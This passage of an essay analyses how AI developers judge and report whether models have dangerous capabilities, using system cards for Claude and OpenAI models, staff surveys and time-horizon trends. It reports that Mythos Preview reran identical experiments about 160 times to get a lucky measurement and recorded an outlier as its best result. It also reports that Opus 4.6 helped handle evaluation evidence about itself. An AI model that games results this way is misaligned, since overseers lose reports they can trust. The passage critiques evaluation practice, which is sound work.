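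The developer can also watch for improvements and repeat the tests. Goemans and colleagues want safety cases to include plans for revising the case and for quickly taking the model offline. They point out that a company has strong financial reasons not to withdraw a product. A company can't withdraw a model it has released for anyone to download, so an inability argument for that model has to hold for as long as people keep copies.

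### How long a finding lasts

Even a sound finding that a model cannot do a task applies only to that model at the time it was tested. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models are quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that the length of task leading models can complete has been doubling every four months, an eightfold increase each year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had estimated a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, or slightly more than a threefold increase each year.

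Suppose a harmful project would take a skilled person eight times as long as the tasks that today's best model completes half the time. That task length, the model's time horizon, would have to double three times to close the gap. This would take 21 months at the older rate and 12 at the newer one. The calculation is crude because tasks can be hard for reasons other than length, and the trend might not continue. It probably also overestimates the time left before a model could complete the project, because models already complete some tasks longer than their time horizon, and an attacker may need only one success.

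A test result for one model stays true when a better model comes out, but people tend to remember it as "AI can't do this", which can become false within months. METR asked models to design new evaluations. Newsroom America says that METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful, but that newer models such as Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Someone who reads only that none of the designs was useful will miss how quickly the models are improving.

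Experts can misjudge the pace of AI progress too. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. The leading model then had a time horizon of about five hours. By early March the estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, and Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative.

The estimate of 12 hours was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains that the model could already do nearly everything in the test, which contained few very long tasks. To show that a model's ability has a limit, evaluators need tasks that it fails, and these are becoming expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers the cost of adding 50 tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Two specialists would have to attempt each task to measure how long it takes,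 which would use 3,200 hours of their time and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

Without such tasks, a developer may have a model that passes every test and so has no failure to reason from. Passing doesn't prove that the model has the capability either, since the tests are only proxies for the real task. The developer could reasonably suspend judgment on whether the model has the capability, but it could no longer use an inability argument. It would have to argue that the model is safe for another reason, such as that its safeguards would work even if the model had the capability.

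## How AI developers report that a capability is ruled out or not

When an AI developer releases a major model, it usually publishes a *system card*, a report on what the model can do and how the developer tested it. The judgments in a card don't always match the developer's decisions. A developer may add safeguards while leaving open whether its model has a dangerous capability. It may also conclude, from evidence it admits is thin, that the model lacks the capability.

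### Safeguards without a verdict

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it tried to find out whether the model could significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model with this ability needs safeguards that the company calls AI Safety Level 3, which include software that blocks dangerous conversations about biological weapons and tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic said in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it hadn't determined whether Opus 4 needed these safeguards, but couldn't rule it out and was applying them as a precaution. Opus 4 had clearly done better than an earlier model on some proxy tasks, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tested before.

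Anthropic suspended judgment and acted as if Opus 4 had the capability. It was still running tests and said it might remove the safeguards if they turned out to be unnecessary, so the question was open in Friedman's sense. It also had a reason to act early regardless of what Opus 4 could do, because it wanted practice running the safeguards before a model definitely needed them.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) treats the system as having "High capability" in biology and chemistry, but says OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is OpenAI's threshold for "High". Three weeks later, the *GPT-5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) used the same wording about the version of GPT-5 that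 reasons at length before answering.

The evidence about ChatGPT agent was mixed. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, picked ten very hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. But it did no better than earlier models on 350 questions about virology experiments. Seven experts who tried it on potentially dangerous tasks rated its success at about 7.7 out of 10 on average, but they also found mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

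OpenAI gave a good reason for caution. Its previous models were already close to the threshold, and several small improvements could carry a model over it even if none of them looked important. Annie had the same problem with her 300 claims. Suppose each new model has a 4% chance of crossing the threshold if no earlier model has. At each release, the developer can disbelieve that the new model crossed it. But after ten releases, the chance that one of them did is about a third.

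"No definitive evidence" is vague, since it would be true whether OpenAI's credence was 0.10 or 0.90. Some readers will take it to mean "we don't think it can", much as the staff would take "I don't believe the note" to clear Ruth. The remark about earlier models suggests a credence well above 0.05, so the company had no grounds to disbelieve the claim and didn't claim to. It could choose the safeguards without settling on a figure, because unnecessary safeguards would do much less harm than a missed danger.

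Both companies did reach conclusions on some questions. Anthropic determined that Opus 4 didn't need the company's next, stricter level of safeguards, and OpenAI judged ChatGPT agent to be below its High threshold for cyberattacks, where the system had performed about as well as o3.

### Tests that Claude Opus 4.6 outgrew

In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed two higher capability thresholds: fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company, and substantially helping the weapons programme of a state with moderate resources.

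Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 describes mostly *rule-out* tests. If a model fails one, the company can be confident that the model is below the capability threshold. If the model passes, the company concludes only that the test is no longer useful for ruling the capability out, not that the model has the capability.

That is almost right, but if failing a test would lower a credence, passing it has to raise the credence a little. Suppose a developer has a credence of 0.20 that a model could replace a researcher. Every model that could do so would pass a particular test, and so would 60% of those that couldn't. Failing the test would lower the credence to 0, and passing it would raise the credence to 0.29. A developer who ignores each test that its model passes will end up with too low a credence.

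Opus 4.6 had passed most of the rule-out tests for automating research. In one, a model has to make a piece of code run faster, and Anthropic estimates that a 300-fold speed-up would take a human expert about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up with the company's standard scaffolding and a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental version. Because the standard scaffolding produced less than half the speed-up the model could achieve, the tests that Opus 4.6 failed may also understate its abilities.

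The results also called for care because staff, under time pressure, had used Opus 4.6 to fix the software that tested it and to analyse the results. The model had therefore helped handle the evidence about itself. Anthropic acknowledged the risk but didn't think this had caused a significant problem, because it had found no sign that the model had dangerous goals of its own.

### None of sixteen

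The automated tests were nearly saturated, so the company relied on its staff's judgment. It asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher, given three months of improvements to its scaffolding and tools. The company reported that none of them thought it could.

At first, eleven people said it was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it. According to Anthropic, several of the five more optimistic people had given other answers that conflicted with this view, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. The company followed up with all five and found that each either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection.

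It was sensible to ask people about answers that seemed contradictory, but the card mentions no such follow-up with the eleven who said no, some of whom might have had too high a threshold in mind. If the manager re-questioned only the witnesses who had accused Ruth, and they all backed down, nobody would be impressed by a final count of zero. Five of the 16 people said yes at first, which is compatible with anywhere from about 11% to 59% of similar staff saying yes.

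Even taken at face value, a result of none out of 16 means that up to about 17% of similar staff could disagree, by the calculation behind the rule of three. That calculation assumes a random sample, which the 16 weren't. The company deliberately included people from general research channels and from maintenance roles, because the heaviest users of the model might have work that is unusually easy to automate. It recognized that people who use a model less also know less about what it can do.

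The wording of the question matters more than the size of the sample. Staff had to say whether the model would reach this level "with over 50% probability". All 16 could have thought there was a 40% chance, and the result would still have been none out of 16. The survey therefore shows that the staff doubted the claim, but not that their credence was anywhere near the illustrative threshold of 0.05. It would have been easy to ask each person for a probability.

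The staff could also agree and still be wrong. They work for one company and use similar tools, so they could all miss the capability for the same reason, perhaps because nobody had yet built the right scaffolding, and asking more colleagues wouldn't help.

The reasons the staff gave are better evidence than the count. They said that Opus 4.6 struggled to revise a plan when it learned something new, lost track of large bodies of code, and had poor taste in choosing simple solutions. The threshold is also high. As Anthropic points out, a model that does most of an entry-level researcher's short tasks hasn't automated the job, which takes weeks of consistent work. Repeated failure at a necessary part of the job is direct evidence against the claim that a model could do the whole job. But the same staff thought that some of these problems came from the tools around the model, and some of the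 staff said the model had enough "raw power" for the work.

Anthropic acknowledged that its conclusion was more tenuous than for any previous model and described a "gray zone" where the distance to the threshold was unclear. Its verdict that the model "does not cross" the threshold expresses disbelief that the model crosses it, but with those qualifications it can hardly count as a claim to know that the model doesn't.

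Anthropic's verdict on whether Opus 4.6 had crossed the automated research threshold made little practical difference. The company's policy requires a model above the threshold to have a certain level of security, and Anthropic to make a written case that it has dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Opus 4.6 already had that level of security, and Anthropic wrote the case even though it believed the model was below the threshold.

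### The less certain verdict on weapons

Because of the verdict on weapons, Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 didn't need the stricter safeguards. Yet it called this rule-out "less clear" than it would have liked.

The automated biology tests were mostly no longer useful for ruling out the capability, so the company relied on experts and on trials with people. In one trial, scientists with PhD-level training used the model to work out how to reconstruct a difficult virus. Their protocols contained an average of 6.6 critical errors out of a possible 18. The company could count the trial as evidence against the capability if the average was above 1.8. It had lowered this limit from 4.5 after further analysis and advice from experts. The change didn't affect the result for Opus 4.6, but it will make it easier to rule out the capability for later models.

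People who used the older Claude Opus 4.5 had made only 5.6 critical errors. They also had four days instead of three, so the comparison is weak evidence of which model was more helpful. In another trial, with 20 molecular biologists, those who used a model scored about twice as high as those who had only the internet. But experts didn't broadly agree that any of the plans was very creative or likely to succeed.

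These results are evidence against the claim, because a protocol with a critical error doesn't work. But the claim is about state weapons programmes, and a state could test a protocol in a laboratory and correct it. Anthropic admitted that it had a limited understanding of who the attackers might be and which abilities would help them, partly because it couldn't access some of the relevant information. More trials of the same kind wouldn't remove this doubt about whether the trials measured the right thing.

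One could object that a developer should treat a model as having the capability until the evidence excludes it. The company more or less did so for automated research, and it had done so for Opus 4. To justify a different approach here, it would have needed either a lower credence that the model had the capability or a reason to think that a missed danger would be less serious. It is implausible that the danger would be less serious when it involves help for state weapons programmes. The company used the experts' findings and a numerical model of the risk to estimate that the model's help to attackers was below the threshold. It warned readers not to rely on this verdict too much, but gave no probability that it was wrong.

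### Replacing the researchers

By April 2026 Anthropic had revised its policy. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company said it would put less emphasis on whether tests rule a capability in or out and more on the overall risk. It still has to say whether each threshold has been crossed.

The thresholds had changed too. To cross the new one for automated research, a model must be able to replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or roughly double the pace of AI progress. That is much harder than replacing one entry-level researcher, so it is easier to judge that a model falls short. But the company also set a separate threshold for models that staff trust with sensitive systems and that could do serious damage if they acted against their users' wishes. It accepted that Mythos Preview and some earlier models had reached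 it.

Anthropic surveyed 18 staff about Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on scaffolding. The company suspected that these numbers would fall if it followed up, as they had with Opus 4.6, but it didn't. The unadjusted answers are more useful to readers. They are surprisingly close to the first answers about Opus 4.6, when five of 16 said yes, even though Mythos Preview was far more capable. The questions weren't quite the same and the groups were small, but a survey whose results hardly change after such a large improvement is a poor way to detect the next one.

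A different measure did register it. The company combines the results of many tests into one score and tracks how fast the score rises from model to model. With Mythos Preview, progress was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the company divided the earlier period from the later one. A steady trend would have helped rule out the doubling, because AI can't have sped up progress if progress hasn't sped up at all.

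Anthropic argued that AI hadn't caused this. It interviewed the people responsible for the advances, who said they had made them without much help from AI. This is only undercutting evidence against the claim that AI was speeding up research. The company's other argument counts directly against the claim. Staff reported that the model made them about four times as productive, but research also needs computing power, and the company estimated that the productivity gain would have to be roughly ten times larger before progress doubled. Outsiders can't check much of this because the details of the advances are commercially sensitive, though the company shared more of them with some external reviewers.

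The main reason for the verdict was daily use. Anthropic said its staff had used the model extensively and it didn't seem close to replacing them. In one of the examples of failure it gave, the model ran about 160 more experiments on identical code to try to get a lucky measurement, then recorded an outlier as its new best result. Staff found these examples by searching reports of problems, and a similar search would turn up embarrassing mistakes by any human researcher. More persuasively, the company said several employees had been working on such problems for months without solving them.

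Daily use is probably a better way than the survey to find out whether the model can do researchers' jobs. A company short of researchers has a strong reason to notice if it can, and the staff were trying to hand over as much work as they could. But they had used Mythos Preview for only about six weeks when the card came out, which isn't long to discover what it might do with better tools. Daily use doesn't help to rule out weapons capabilities, because the staff don't try to make weapons in their work.

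This evidence is also hard to pass on. Readers can judge a published test that a model failed, but if they are told only that the model "does not seem close" to replacing anyone, they have to trust the person who says so. Anthropic admitted that it is difficult to make the basis for this judgment clear to others. A company could write the same sentence after investigating carefully or because it wanted to release its model, so the verdict is more credible when people outside the company have tested the model too. Testers who gave Mythos Preview an unpublished research problem found that it rediscovered four of the five main insights behind the solution, compared with two for Opus 4.6, but that it drew overconfident conclusions and didn't test its ideas enough.

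Anthropic had much better evidence for a positive claim about the same model. Mythos Preview had found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself, and it had completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours. Anthropic could reasonably claim to know that the model had these abilities, because it had seen the model use them. Largely because of these abilities, it gave access only to selected partners, although its policy on catastrophic risks didn't require that.

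### Low risk without a rule-out

Later in 2026, Anthropic released several more models, including one in two versions. According to its system card, Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 is the same model without some of those safeguards, for a few trusted partners. The table shows what Anthropic concluded about three capabilities. "Known weapons" means helping someone with basic technical training make an existing type of chemical or biological weapon, and "new weapons" means helping experts develop a new one that could do far more damage.

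| Model | Known weapons | New weapons | Automating AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Hard to be confident; safeguards applied | Judged absent | Judged absent, with less confidence than for any earlier model |
| Mythos 5 | Treated as present | Judged absent, but much less clearly than before | Judged absent |
| Opus 5 | Treated as present | Judged absent | Judged absent |
| Mythos 5.1 | Judged present | Judged absent, with some uncertainty | Risk judged low |

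Anthropic left open whether Opus 4 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and applied safeguards. It did the same the next year for Mythos Preview and Opus 5. With Mythos 5.1, it moved from suspending judgment to believing that the model could give such help.

It released that model to the public anyway, as Fable 5.1. Its case for safety no longer depends on what the model can't do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 argues that blocking software, limits on access and security against theft keep the risk of catastrophe from known weapons low, though not negligible. This could be wrong if somebody finds a way around the safeguards, but a model that passes every biology test doesn't refute it. The company also said that once the safeguards are in place, it may discuss in less detail whether a model has crossed the threshold. That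 is reasonable for the company, but outsiders will know less about what the model can do.

The verdict on automated research changed less than its wording suggests. Anthropic described the risk from Mythos 5.1 as low because the model was still much less capable than the company's human researchers, which is still a claim that the model can't do something. For Opus 5, Anthropic based the same verdict mainly on daily use and on internal measures of research speed, which it publishes only in part for competitive reasons. It still reported the old rule-out tests but no longer relied on them, since the model had beaten the best human results on all but two.

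The definition of the "new weapons" threshold changed during the year. In April, a model crossed it if it could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team with expert support. Anthropic conceded that, read very literally, this already applied to Mythos Preview and many other models, because they made such people more productive. It said it had meant something bigger, like having a world-leading expert always available, and would probably change the wording. By July, the model had to be able to replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit.

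The new definition is clearer and may describe the danger better. But the company adopted it after its models had arguably met the old one, which is awkward for the same reason as choosing the margin of an equivalence test after seeing the data. Mythos 5 came in between. According to a copy of its summary, *Claude Fable 5*, the company thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but still judged that it hadn't crossed the threshold. The "not crossed" in each card therefore doesn't mean that nothing has changed.

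Anthropic's uncertain verdict on Opus 5 rests on another uncertain verdict, the one on Mythos 5. Anthropic ran no trials with people for Opus 5 because it considered the model less capable than Mythos 5. The two did about equally well on the automated biology tests, but the company ranked Opus 5 lower because the model tended to get lost in checking its own work. In one experiment, a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would attach to a particular muscle protein but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. Opus 5 gave up on telling the two proteins apart in its first attempt and produced 17 unranked designs, then produced nothing in its second.

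Three runs are very few, though the difference was large. Even if Opus 5 really is weaker, that shows only that it is no more likely than Mythos 5 to have crossed the threshold. If the credence for Mythos 5 was 0.15, the credence for Opus 5 could be anything up to 0.15, and the company would need further evidence about Opus 5 itself to lower it to 0.05.
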